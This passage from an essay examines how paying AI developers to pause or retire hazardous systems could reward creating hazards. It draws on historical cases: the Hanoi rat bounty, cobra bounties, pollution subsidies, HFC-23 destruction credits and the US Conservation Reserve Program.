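# Perverse incentives in paying AI developers to pause, retire or stop hazardous systems

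## How paying to remove a hazard can reward creating it

A perverse incentive is a reward that makes people do more of what the payer wanted less of. Offering money to end a harmful activity carries this risk because it also rewards people for being engaged in that activity when the money arrives. Governments have paid farmers to leave land idle, fishing crews to scrap their boats and power companies to close plants. A government, a charitable fund or a competitor could likewise pay a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level) to pause a training run, permanently withdraw a model or give up a line of work that looks too dangerous. A compensation scheme is a standing offer of this kind, or a legal duty to pay developers that a regulator stops. If developers come to expect the money, some may start hazardous projects they would otherwise have skipped,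 expand or prolong such projects, or exaggerate the danger.

### Rats in Hanoi, cobras in Delhi

An early case with archival evidence comes from French-ruled Hanoi in 1902. The historian Michael Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that he found it by accident in the colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence. Brown rats flourished in the modern sewers the French had built in their quarter of the city. Plague was spreading from southern China, and researchers had recently identified rat fleas as the carrier, so the health authorities wanted the rats killed. *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, a longer account that Vann gave to Franceschini, reports that the Vietnamese sewer workers refused the job and went on strike. Officials then offered the public about a cent per rat, and asked only for the tail to avoid having thousands of dead rats brought to city hall.

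After about three months officials noticed live rats without tails on the edge of the city. Villagers were farming rats, cutting off their tails to hand in for the bounty and letting the animals go to breed. Smugglers were also bringing in rats from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam.

The evidence for rat farming in Hanoi is decent but patchy. Vann started with a dossier of roughly a hundred printed forms that listed daily kill totals from the spring and summer of 1902 without explaining them, then spent years filling in the story from other archives, memoirs and medical records. On the radio programme Freakonomics, Vann put the peak at 20,114 rats on June 12, while Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*, which describes the paper trail as disorganized and incomplete, gives 20,112 on June 21. The accounts also disagree on whether the big daily totals came from hired exterminators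 or from bounty hunters. None of them estimates the number of farms or the share of tails that came from them. People in Hanoi did breed rats for the bounty, but nobody can say whether the city ended up with more rats than it would have had without one.

The better-known story is set in Delhi, and there is little evidence for it. The British supposedly offered a bounty for cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, the government cancelled the bounty, and the breeders released their stock. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after the story in 2001. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) called it apocryphal. Friends of Snakes Society, a snake-rescue group in India, later searched the newspapers and government files of the period and published the result as *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*.

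The breeding allegations that the rescue group found concern Madras, Bengal and Bombay, not Delhi. Madras paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million dead snakes in about a year, and in May 1873 it cut the reward and restricted it to cobras. A London newspaper reported an allegation that some people had bred cobras for the money, but doubted that anyone would need to, given how many wild snakes there were. In 1877 the Bombay government refused to raise its rewards for snakes because that would "put a premium on breeding them", but it cited no case of anyone doing so. Ten years later it consulted the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary, H. M. Phipson, answered that breeding snakes in confinement for the reward was "highly improbable". The rescue group found no record of a breeding operation or of a prosecution.

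The Delhi story should not count as evidence, although missing records can't prove that nobody ever bred cobras for the reward, and the society may be biased because it cares about the reputation of snakes. The files do show that officials worried about manufactured claims from early on, and that this worry alone was enough to keep rewards low.

### Why anyone pays

A government that fears such claims could forbid the activity, but it often pays instead, usually to win the consent of those it regulates. The economist Wallace Oates observed that polluters respond much more favourably to help with clean-up costs than to rules that make them bear those costs themselves. Kohn's *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions* quotes this remark to explain why economists never quite gave up on subsidies. Stuart Mestelman, who did much of the modelling on the question, defended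 subsidies as a second-best option where a tax is politically impossible.

The law sometimes requires a government to pay. In the United States, for example, the government owes an owner compensation when a rule burdens property so heavily that it amounts to a regulatory taking. Paying can also be faster than a ban, which may need a statute and then has to survive lawsuits, whereas a willing seller can sign a contract within a week. Where inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban, payment gives the owner a reason to cooperate.

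An owner who expects a ban without compensation has a strong reason to use the asset while it is still legal, whether by felling the trees, catching the fish, or finishing and releasing the model. The prospect of payment removes this reason to rush, but it can also encourage people to create hazards so that they will be paid to remove them. The case for paying depends on which of these two incentives is larger.

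### Entry, scale, persistence and exaggeration

An expected payment can increase a hazard, or the amount paid to remove it, in four ways. New firms may start the activity (entry), as the rat farmers did. Existing firms may expand it (scale). Owners may keep running what they would otherwise have shut down (persistence). The Hanoi villagers who released tailless rats to breed did something similar. Claimants may also overstate the danger, the quantity or the loss (exaggeration), which need not increase the actual hazard.

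For entry the condition is short. Suppose a project costs *k* to build and earns *v*, after running costs, if it operates. With probability *q* the authority stops it before it earns anything and pays the firm *P*. A firm that looks only at the average outcome will build if

(1 − *q*)*v* + *qP* > *k*

Suppose a system costs *k* = 100 to build and would earn *v* = 60, and the firm has a *q* = 0.3 chance of being paid *P* = 200 to stop. Without the scheme, the firm would lose 40, so it stays out. With the scheme, its expected return is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 200 = 102, which exceeds the cost, so it builds the system for the chance of being paid to stop.

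The margin here is thin, and the firm stays out again if *P* drops below about 193 or *q* below about 0.29. The left-hand side of the condition is a weighted average of *v* and *P*, so a project that earns less than it costs can meet the condition only if *P* is larger than *k*. A payment that only refunds what the firm spent will therefore never draw it into a project that was going to lose money.

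Refunds do affect profitable projects. Suppose *v* = 120, with *k* and *q* as before. If the authority stops projects without paying, the expected return is 84 and the firm stays out. If it refunds the 100, the expected return is 114 and the firm builds. With the refund, the firm can ignore the chance that its project turns out too dangerous to run, because someone else bears that loss. This moral hazard is the central worry in the theory of compensated land takings.

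The same calculation applies to scale, for each additional machine. Suppose a firm's eleventh machine would cost 100 and earn 60. A scheme that pays 200 per machine makes it worth buying. The calculation for persistence is slightly different because the owner has already spent the building cost. Suppose an ageing plant loses 50 a year, and the owner sees a 0.3 chance that the government will buy it out for 200 at the end of the year. The expected payment is 60, which is more than the year's loss, so the owner keeps the plant open instead of closing it today.

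A firm can raise both *q* and *P* by exaggerating. Authorities tend to spend their money on whatever looks most dangerous, so a firm can raise *q* by appearing more dangerous. It gains from doing so whenever *P* is larger than *v*, because the owner then prefers a stop order to a running business. In the example, raising *q* from 0.3 to 0.4 lifts the expected return from 102 to 116, so the firm would spend up to 14 to achieve it. It could spend the money on alarming publicity or on making the project more dangerous in fact, and the expected return is the same either way. Overstating the lost profit raises *P*. When *q* is 0.3, each extra 10 that the authority accepts adds 3 to the expected return.

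These effects depend on what firms expect when they decide whether to build a hazardous system. A payment that no firm expected cannot have encouraged anyone to build one, but it may well encourage later firms, because they have seen the government pay before.

### Why a subsidy draws firms in and a tax does not

Economists encountered the entry problem in a debate about pollution. A government can charge a factory for each unit it emits or pay it for each unit it refrains from emitting. At the same rate, both policies give the factory the same reason to cut back. If the rate is 5, emitting one more unit of smoke costs the factory 5, either in charges or in lost subsidy.

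The tax and the subsidy leave the factory with different amounts of money. If the rate is *t*, the factory's emissions are *e*, and the government measures reductions from a level *b*, the tax costs the factory *te* and the subsidy pays it *t*(*b* − *e*). The subsidy is therefore the same as charging the factory *te* and paying it a fixed sum *tb*. The fixed sum doesn't change how much an existing factory emits, but it makes owning a factory more profitable, which will attract new factories if they also qualify.

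A hypothetical industry shows how strong this effect can be. Each firm has fixed costs of 100 plus variable costs equal to the square of its output, and each unit of output causes one unit of emissions. At a price of P, customers buy 2,600 − 100P units. Under competition, the price settles at 20, and 60 firms make 10 units each. The government then sets a rate of 3.6, either as a tax on each unit of emissions or as a subsidy for each unit by which a firm keeps its emissions below 10.

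| | Price | Output per firm | Firms | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any policy | 20.00 | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Tax or subsidy, before firms enter or leave | 20.83 | 8.6 | 60 | 517 |
| Tax, long run | 23.60 | 10 | 24 | 240 |
| Subsidy, long run | 19.60 | 8 | 80 | 640 |

At first, the tax and the subsidy cut emissions equally. But the taxed firms make losses while the subsidized firms make profits, a difference of *tb*, or 36 per firm. Firms therefore leave the taxed industry until the remaining ones break even at a higher price, while new firms enter the subsidized industry until the profit is gone. Each subsidized firm is cleaner than before, but there are a third more firms, so the industry emits more than it did before the subsidy.

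According to Kohn, William Baumol and Wallace Oates were the first to recognize this. They warned that a subsidy may reduce a firm's emissions but "is apt to increase the emissions of the industry". Their book has a three-page proof, which they credit to Eytan Sheshinski, but no worked examples. Kohn also reports Mestelman's explanation that the price has to fall in this simple case because, if it rose, some firms would turn down the subsidy, expand, and make money at the higher price.

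Total emissions do not always rise under the subsidy, though. In Mestelman's simulations, they rose in some cases but fell when firms polluted less per unit as they shrank, or when new firms bid up the cost of scarce managers and so deterred others from entering. Kohn adds that firms may install cleaner equipment. Examples that assume a fixed emission rate leave out these effects, and so they show the subsidy at its worst.

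The dispute is older than Baumol and Oates's book. In 1966 Morton Kamien, Nancy Schwartz and Trenery Dolbear argued that bribes and charges are asymmetrical, since a firm that expects a bribe for cutting back has reason to start from a higher level of waste. Two years later Plott and Mestelman (1968), in *A Note on the Symmetry between Bribes and Charges*, built a model in which the bribe gives the best result and the tax does not. They concluded that neither policy is better in general, because each such finding depends on the features of the model. Nault, in *Equivalence of Taxes and Subsidies in the Control of Production Externalities*, holds that a government can use either a tax or a subsidy to meet one or two policy targets, and can then choose between them on other grounds, such as fairness. These replies weaken any claim that subsidies always backfire, but they don't change the fact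 that a payment of *tb* gives firms a reason to join an industry if anyone who joins can collect it.

### A bargain among a fixed set of parties

Defenders of negotiated payments have a reply that goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, whose essay *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) did most to make such payments respectable. Coase objected to the habit of asking only how to restrain the party that does the harm. He argued that stopping the harm hurts that party too, and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious of the two harms.

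His example is a farmer whose neighbour keeps cattle that stray into the crops. Suppose the crop on a tract is worth $12 and costs $10 to grow, so the farmer gains $2, and the cattle-raiser must pay for damage, which has reached $3. The cattle-raiser would pay anything under $3 for the farmer to leave the tract uncultivated, and the farmer would accept anything over $2, so they agree on a sum in between. Cultivation ends and both are better off, which is the intended result of a payment to stop.

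Coase then changes the numbers and arrives at something very like a manufactured claim. A crop on a strip along the cattle's regular route would be worth $10 and cost $11 to grow, so without the cattle nobody would plant it. But if the farmer plants it and the cattle eat it all, the cattle-raiser owes the farmer $10. The farmer would lose $1 and the cattle-raiser $10, so the farmer can ask the cattle-raiser for money in return for not planting the strip.

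Coase did not see this as a problem. The farmer can't demand more than it would cost to fence off the strip, or so much that the cattle-raiser would move away. The payment also doesn't grow with the herd, so the deal shifts income from one neighbour to the other without changing how the land and cattle are used. His defenders can make the same argument for a buyout negotiated with a known group of firms. If the list is closed and the sum is fixed, an outsider can't earn the payment (*tb* in the pollution example) by entering the business, so the subsidy's long-run problem doesn't arise.

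This holds only when there is one farmer and one strip. If anyone could buy land along the route and threaten to plant it, the cattle-raiser would face many claimants, and the total he had to pay might well drive him out. A closed list of claimants also doesn't stop those on it from inflating their claims before they sign, as the farmer with the worthless strip could. A contract with three named AI developers would be fairly close to Coase's case of two neighbours, but a statute that compensates any developer whom a regulator stops would be far from it.

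Coase himself might not have relied heavily on the example. Later economists turned his argument into the Coase theorem, which says, roughly, that if bargaining is costless, the parties reach the efficient outcome no matter who holds the rights at the start. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, points out that Coase did not set out to offer a theorem or regard this proposition as his central insight. On Medema's reading, Coase used costless bargaining as a convenient fiction to expose flaws in the older theory that favoured taxes. It is a weak foundation for a real scheme, which would involve lawyers, private information and new entrants.

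### Baselines and additionality

A payer needs to know the baseline, which is what would have happened without the payment, and usually doesn't. On the strip of land, the true baseline is no crop, so the cattle-raiser's money changes nothing. A reduction has additionality if it would not have happened without the payment, and the farmer's promise has none. A neighbour who knows what it costs to grow wheat can tell that the farmer threatens to plant only to get paid, even if he still has to pay. A government dealing with a firm over a secret project often can't tell, because only the firm knows the project's costs and prospects.

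In the invented industry, the government pays 80 firms for each staying 2 units below a baseline of 10. It has recorded 160 units of abatement and spent 576 on them, but actual emissions have risen by 40. Every firm met its terms honestly. The error comes from the baseline, which treats each newcomer as a factory that would have existed anyway and polluted at the old rate.

In 2007 Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, began paying hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail. Robert Holtfreter, the Auburn University researcher who monitored the programme, told Freakonomics that he had estimated the initial population at about 1,000. After a year and a half, hunters had claimed more than 1,000 kills, yet his tracking data showed the herd growing. Some hunters reported 30 kills in two weeks in places where he thought that was impossible, including a sandy hill that tanks drive over. A local meat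 processor described callers who wanted tails from carcasses, and a taxidermist had heard of people who wanted them from farm pigs, though the post's wildlife staff said they had no record of such fraud.

False tails would explain why the kill count was too high, but not why there were more pigs. The more likely causes of the increase are the end of a drought and the cafeteria scraps that the post gave hunters as bait, which fed far more pigs than the hunters shot. A payer who counts tails can't tell these explanations apart. The post ended the bounty after spending about $125,000 over three years.

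Sometimes a claim that looks manufactured passes the test. Phipson thought the Indian breeding rumours came from people who collected snakes' eggs, kept them until they hatched, and claimed the reward if the young were venomous. He wanted officials to encourage the practice. If the eggs would have hatched in the wild, he was right, because each reward meant one fewer venomous snake, even though the collector had waited until it qualified for payment. If the collectors had bred the parents, killing the hatchling would not have benefited the public, but the official paying the reward would have seen an identical snake.

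To distinguish a hazard that already existed from one created for the payment, the payer would have to know where it came from. Most schemes instead use something easier to observe, such as past output or installed capacity, which claimants can often change themselves. For example, some chemical factories earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerant, and could produce more of the gas by making more refrigerant.

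## Factories paid to destroy the waste gas HFC-23

Those factories could also produce more HFC-23 by running the process carelessly. The refrigerant, HCFC-22, is used in air conditioners and as a raw material for fluorine plastics. Manufacturers make it by adding fluorine to chloroform, and some of the chloroform takes up too much fluorine and turns into HFC-23. A plant that does nothing to prevent this generates 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, according to Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, a report by the ozone treaty's scientific panel. HFC-23 has a few niche uses, but most plants have no use for it, and the cheapest option is to vent it into the air.

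A tonne of vented HFC-23 warms the planet about as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010). The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, limited the emissions of industrialized countries. Its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let them meet part of their obligations by buying credits from projects in developing countries. The CDM Executive Board, a UN body, approved the methods for counting reductions. Each credit represented a reduction of one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases, so a factory that burned a tonne of HFC-23 could claim roughly 11,700 credits.

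### What the waste was worth

Take a plant that generates 3 tonnes of HFC-23 per 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, and a credit price of €10. Each tonne of refrigerant comes with 0.03 tonnes of waste gas, and burning that gas earns

0.03 × 11,700 × €10 = €3,510

before the cost of destruction. The cost was small. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* puts it below €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which is less than €351 in this example. Credits peaked above €24 in 2008, and at that price the same 0.03 tonnes would have earned more than €8,400. An advocacy site gives an even wider margin: in River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*, buyers pay around $140,000 in credits per tonne of HFC-23, some 70 times what it costs to incinerate.

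A Macmillan textbook reports a calculation by Michael Wara, a Stanford law professor, that in some years the companies made more than twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, HCFC-22. If that ratio held at €10 a credit and a 3% waste rate, HCFC-22 was selling for less than about €1,750 a tonne. Wara says in the textbook that a company in this position is now in the carbon business. Carbon Market Watch compares profits instead, and puts those from credits at up to five times those from selling HCFC-22.

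This is the scale effect in an extreme form. The plant in the example keeps at least €3,159 per tonne of HCFC-22 refrigerant after burning the waste, so it could give the refrigerant away and still make a profit if a tonne cost less than that to produce. It could also earn more without increasing production, because letting the waste rate rise from 1.5% to 3% adds about €1,755 per tonne of HCFC-22.

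When a plant makes extra HFC-23 only to destroy it, the harm comes from the credits. Suppose a plant generates one unnecessary tonne of HFC-23, destroys it and sells 11,700 credits to a European power company. The amount of HFC-23 in the atmosphere is the same as if the plant had done nothing, but the power company may now emit 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide that it would otherwise have had to avoid. Any unnecessary HCFC-22 also does damage when it leaks, because it is a greenhouse gas 1,810 times as strong as carbon dioxide.

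### Evidence from the plants

Wara (2007) warned about the cost in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, a commentary in Nature. He told Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007) that the credits were directing rich countries' climate money for developing countries into this one industry, which was "probably not the best way" to spend it. Fixing a factory cost a couple of million dollars, while industrialized countries had spent billions on the credits. SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction*, drawing on a New York Times report of December 2006, describes a planned incinerator in Quzhou, China, that would cost $5 million to build and earn about $500 million in credits. The factory's owners were to share the profit with a Chinese government energy fund and with the consultants and bankers who had arranged the deal.

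Wara's comparison shows that buyers overpaid, since paying for the incinerators directly would have destroyed the same gas for a small fraction of the money. The wide margin gave plants a reason to produce extra waste gas so they could be paid to destroy it, but it doesn't show that they did. A plant could have earned that margin by burning only waste it would have generated anyway. Finding out whether plants produced extra gas requires comparing how they behaved when the money was available and when it wasn't.

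*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011) used data from the registered projects to compare periods when a plant could claim credits with periods when the rules prevented it. Plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits. This design is good because it can compare a plant with itself, so differences in equipment or location matter less. However, something else, such as demand for refrigerant, may have changed at the same time, and there were few plants to study. Carbon Pulse counted only 19 HFC-23 projects that ever received credits, although they received more than 540 million, around a third of all the credits the CDM issued.

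A second pattern is harder to explain by demand. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reviewed the controversy in a response to the World Bank (EIA 2010). It reported that several plants' yearly HCFC-22 production matched the amount eligible for crediting, whereas before the credits it had been lower or had varied more. Demand for the refrigerant is unlikely to equal the amount eligible under the UN rule year after year.

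Carbon Market Watch (2011), then called CDM Watch, went further and claimed that monitoring data from all the registered projects showed that operators intentionally ran their plants to maximize credits. Production figures cannot prove intent, and the claim should not count as separate confirmation of Schneider's result because the campaigners seem to have relied on much the same analysis.

The World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, published a Q&A defending the method. According to EIA, which is not a neutral source, the Bank dismissed all the evidence. The UN's methodology panel, by contrast, investigated and confirmed major loopholes, according to Carbon Market Watch, and the Executive Board suspended the method in 2010. The suspension is stronger evidence of a problem than the campaigners' accusations, because the Board itself had approved the method. Calel (2011), in a comment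 also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found Schneider's evidence compelling and concluded that the safeguards had failed.

A later economic analysis, reported by Carbon Pulse, found that over-crediting and under-crediting may have roughly cancelled out. It agreed that some projects had received far too many credits, including plants that had increased production in 2001–2004, when the CDM was setting their baselines. But it also found that other projects received too few, which can happen when a plant destroys more gas than the rules allow it to claim. If a plant burns 30 tonnes of HFC-23 and the rules credit only 20, the other 10 are a real reduction that nobody can use to justify emissions elsewhere.

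Stricter treatment of other plants may have offset the excess credits. That would be reassuring about the climate accounts, but much less so about incentives, because the plants with inflated baselines still received those credits. It is also unclear how many of the plants that expanded in 2001–2004 did so to earn credits, since an ordinary rise in sales would look the same in the records.

### Russia without the limits

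The clearest evidence comes from Russia, where plants earned credits under Joint Implementation, a separate Kyoto scheme with weaker international oversight. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined all three Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another very strong greenhouse gas. All three produced more waste gas than ever before once they could earn credits by doing so.

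The scheme began crediting in 2008. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that in 2011 the three projects removed safeguards from their project documents and then increased production of the waste gas. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* locates the increases at the KCKK Polymer plant in the Kirov region and at a HaloPolymer plant. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that at least two plants made more waste gas without a corresponding increase in their main product, which is what one would expect if the waste had become the more valuable output.

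The study covered only three projects and had no comparison group of similar plants without credits. But all three changed course in the same year, just after dropping the same kind of restriction, which is hard to explain as coincidence. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, Anja Kollmuss said that researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the accusation. Lambert Schneider disclosed that he was a member of the CDM's Executive Board when the paper appeared, so he knew the subject from inside the body that ran the larger scheme.

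Joint Implementation, the scheme that credited the waste-gas projects, also had wider problems. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, judged about three-quarters of its credits unlikely to represent additional reductions. They estimated that using these credits may have let global emissions rise by about 600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Of the six largest project types they assessed in detail, only one, which cut nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants, had high environmental integrity overall. Paying plants to cut a waste gas can therefore be reasonable, and the problem with HFC-23 had more to do with the size of the reward and how easily operators could produce more gas.

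### Which safeguards worked

The CDM's first safeguard was to restrict eligibility to plants that had been making HCFC-22 in the early 2000s, so a company could not build a new plant and then collect credits for burning its waste. The rule worked, in that although the eligible plants may have produced too much HFC-23, the credits did not set off the construction boom that subsidy theory predicts when any newcomer can collect.

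The rule left new plants with no reason to destroy the HFC-23 they made. In 2010 Carbon Market Watch noted that emissions of the gas were still increasing because of plants outside the CDM. Governments could have ordered those plants to burn their waste gas, but paying the old plants may have discouraged this. If a country had made destruction compulsory everywhere, its credited plants would have had trouble arguing that their own reductions were additional, which would have put at risk credits worth far more than the incinerators cost.

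The CDM also limited how much an eligible plant could claim by capping both the credited waste rate (the quantity of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22) and the amount of refrigerant production it would credit. These limits contained the loss but gave operators a target. Suppose the cap is 3% and a careful operator could run at 1.5%. The lower rate would earn half as many credits per tonne of refrigerant, so the operator has an incentive to let the rate rise to the cap but not beyond it. The match EIA found between output and the creditable amount looks like the same behaviour applied to production.

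The ceilings did have some effect. In Russia, the projects raised their waste gas production to unprecedented levels after they removed their safeguards. The comparison is loose, since the plants and the oversight differed, but it suggests that even a cap set too high prevents a good deal of extra waste gas production. The weakness of such a cap is that it is based on past performance, which includes any sloppiness the operator had no reason to correct.

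Schneider proposed to fix this by replacing each plant's own record with an ambitious benchmark for HFC-23 generated per tonne of HCFC-22. Suppose the benchmark is 1%, the low end of the range for unmitigated plants. A plant that burns all its waste then earns €1,170 per tonne of HCFC-22 whether it generates 1% or 3%, and any waste above the benchmark only adds to its incineration bill. Plants would no longer gain from generating more waste per tonne, but they would still earn some credits for each extra tonne of HCFC-22, so the scheme would still need a limit on creditable production. After the suspension, the methodology panel drafted a new version of the rules, which the Board was due to discuss at a meeting starting on 30 May 2011. By then the credit price was three years past its peak, and new rules could not affect the credits that plants had already sold.

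The European Union took a blunter approach and stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its emissions trading scheme from 2013. This was the most dependable way to stop plants from making extra waste to claim credits, because a plant gains nothing from extra waste if the main buyers won't pay for its destruction. Nobody had to work out a plant's true waste rate or its motives. But the ban also removed the financial reason to burn the waste that plants could not avoid making. Once credits lose their value, an incinerator that exists only to earn them just costs the plant money, even if it is cheap to run.

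### From payment to a legal duty

Governments dealt with that problem by making destruction compulsory. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Since 2020, or since ratification if that came later, each party has had to destroy the HFC-23 that its HCFC-22 plants generate "to the extent practicable". By the end of 2023, every country that reported making HCFC-22 had ratified the amendment. The Protocol's Multilateral Fund still supports projects that help developing countries comply, but plants no longer earn 11,700 credits for each tonne of HFC-23 they burn.

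Megumi Seki, who heads the Protocol's secretariat, told Inside Climate News that neither the treaty nor any later decision defines "practicable", and that there are no specific targets for reducing HFC-23 emissions. Incinerators installed in China during the CDM years could destroy 99% or more of the gas, according to the outlet's *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. Projects backed by the Multilateral Fund aim for emissions of about 0.1% of HCFC-22 output.

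Scientists can check national reports by measuring the concentration of HFC-23 in the air at remote stations and calculating global emissions from its rise. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, by Adam, Western and colleagues, found that emissions fell from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023. They fell even though reported HCFC-22 production grew by 15% over the same years, but the fall was much smaller than governments reported. The ozone treaty's technical advisers extended the comparison to 2024 in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026).

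| | Reported by governments | Derived from the atmosphere |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2023 | 959 tonnes | about 14,000 tonnes |
| World, 2024 | 1,003 tonnes | about 14,000 tonnes |
| China, 2023 | 902 tonnes | about 5,600 tonnes (eastern China only) |
| HFC-23 emissions as a share of HCFC-22 output, 2023 | 0.1–0.3% | 1.1% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the reported figures cover only by-product emissions from making HCFCs and HFCs. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel added every other source it knew of, including the plastics industry and leaks from old equipment, and arrived at 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes a year. That leaves about 10,000 tonnes a year, equivalent to about 117 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at the old conversion rate. The panel found no known source large enough to explain the difference, and questioned whether the data that governments report are complete.

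Eastern China accounts for about 40% of the gap, going by measurements at the Gosan station on a South Korean island. The source of the rest is less clear. Montzka and colleagues could trace only 43% of the world's 2023 emissions to particular regions, and they had no atmospheric estimates after 2019 for India, Russia or the United States. They say that plants may destroy less HFC-23 than they report, or that an unknown or underestimated source may have grown since 2015. They still read the data as evidence that plants destroy a lot of the gas, because emissions are about half of what they would be if every HCFC-22 plant vented all its waste.

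China's account is much more favourable. In September 2026 the vice-minister Xu Bijiu said that the country had destroyed 17,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year over the previous five years (张, 2026, *La Chine dépasse ses objectifs de réduction des gaz*). China has revised its figures sharply before. According to the industry notice *Measures Announced to Reduce Global HFC-23 Emissions*, an earlier report stated that Chinese plants had incinerated 49% of their HFC-23 in 2018, and China later corrected the share incinerated or collected to 99.8%. A correction of that size may be legitimate, for instance if the first count left out some plants, but atmospheric measurements offer little support for the higher figure.

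Measured emissions were closer to those expected from official reports during the years of the credit scheme. From 1995 to 2014, the two differed by only 700 tonnes a year on average. This includes 2010 and 2011, when CDM projects reported destroying nearly 10,000 tonnes a year, mostly in China. So the plants did burn the gas they were paid to burn. This does not rule out that they made too much of it, because gas that a plant makes and then destroys never reaches the air.

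The gap opened in 2015 and had reached about 15,000 tonnes a year by 2019. Over the same period, a few developing countries began to report much more destruction than before. Nobody has established the cause, but the change in incentives may explain it. A plant in the CDM gained by generating extra waste, but it had to document the destruction to get its credits. When a plant is instead required to destroy the gas, it saves money by burning less than it reports, and the checks are weaker. Seki told Inside Climate News that the secretariat takes the reported amounts "at the face value" and had no cases of non-compliance under investigation.

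IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations, recorded that the mismatch between monitoring and reporting was among the more contentious items at the parties' meeting in November 2025. A year later the parties met in Kigali, where they had adopted the amendment, and KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reported renewed calls for better estimates and monitoring of HFC-23.

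## Farmers paid to idle cropland and close livestock farms

A chemical plant in the HFC-23 scheme could enlarge its claim by running its process carelessly. Similarly, when a government pays farmers to stop growing crops, they can plough grassland that was never worth ploughing and then offer to stop. The United States had to guard against this in 1985, when Congress created the Conservation Reserve Program (CRP) to take fragile cropland out of production. The Netherlands had a related problem from 2020, when its government announced it would buy out livestock farms near protected natural areas.

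### Renting fragile land

Under the Conservation Reserve Program (CRP), the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rents land from farmers for 10 to 15 years. The farmers plant grass or trees to hold the soil, and USDA usually pays half the cost of planting. GAO's *Conservation Reserve Program Could Be Less Costly and More Effective* (1989), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, counted 28 million acres under contract by December 1988. The rent averaged $48.50 an acre per year, or about $1.4 billion a year in total. USDA estimated that the programme saved 574 million tons of soil a year. Congress also wanted it to reduce crop surpluses and support farm incomes, which gave USDA less reason to avoid overpaying.

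Only land with a history of growing crops could enter the programme, so a farmer couldn't collect rent for not planting wheat on an old pasture. A rule like this works best when the history has to predate the scheme. If recent crops count, farmers can profit from ploughing up pasture. Suppose a farmer loses $60 an acre by growing poor crops on pasture for long enough to qualify, and the government's rent then exceeds the value of the grazing by $20 an acre each year. Over a ten-year contract, the farmer gains $140 an acre.

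In the early rounds, at least two-thirds of a field also had to be losing soil at three times the rate it could tolerate. Farmers influence that rate, so someone who had already terraced a hillside might have failed this test while a careless neighbour passed. GAO describes another route into the programme that relied mainly on potential erosion, the soil a field would lose if it were bare. This is much harder to manipulate because it depends on things like slope and soil type.

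The "sodbuster" rule, in the same law, covered fragile land that farmers had not yet ploughed. Farmers who ploughed it without protecting the soil could lose their federal price and income support. USDA's Economic Research Service describes this rule, the "swampbuster" rule for wetlands and the conservation compliance rule as preconditions for that support. Conservation compliance applied to highly erodible land already under crops, including CRP land that returned to production.

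The cropland requirement removed the reward for ploughing pasture to enrol it. The sodbuster rule penalised ploughing fragile land for any reason, including to replace a field just rented to the government. It did little to deter farmers who received no federal support, and it did not cover less erodible grassland. USDA also weakened conservation compliance, which in GAO's view removed the only non-monetary pressure to enrol the worst land. At the end of 1988, 70% of the most erodible eligible acres were still outside the programme.

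### How the ceiling became the price

USDA asked each farmer to name a rent. It set a ceiling for each of 139 areas and accepted every eligible bid at or below it. Farmers did not know the ceilings in the first two rounds, in March and May 1986, according to *Bidding in the Conservation Reserve Program*. By the third round, in August, trade journals and farm magazines had printed them. The *National Survey of Farmer Attitudes* (1986) found that farmers also heard them from people they knew. The Secretary of Agriculture had decided never to lower a ceiling, so a farmer could rely on the previous round's figure.

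A hypothetical farmer would accept $25 an acre and thinks the ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere from $25 to $45. A higher bid earns more if USDA accepts it but is more likely to fail. His best bid is $35, which has an even chance of success. Then a magazine reports that the ceiling is $45. The farmer bids $45 and gets it. So does a neighbour who would have accepted $40, and USDA can no longer tell from the bids which land is cheap to retire. Secrecy would have solved only part of the problem, since the farmer would have asked for $10 more than he needed even without knowing the ceiling.

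The real bids moved in the same way. The table combines GAO's figures on bids with rents and soil savings from USDA ERS.

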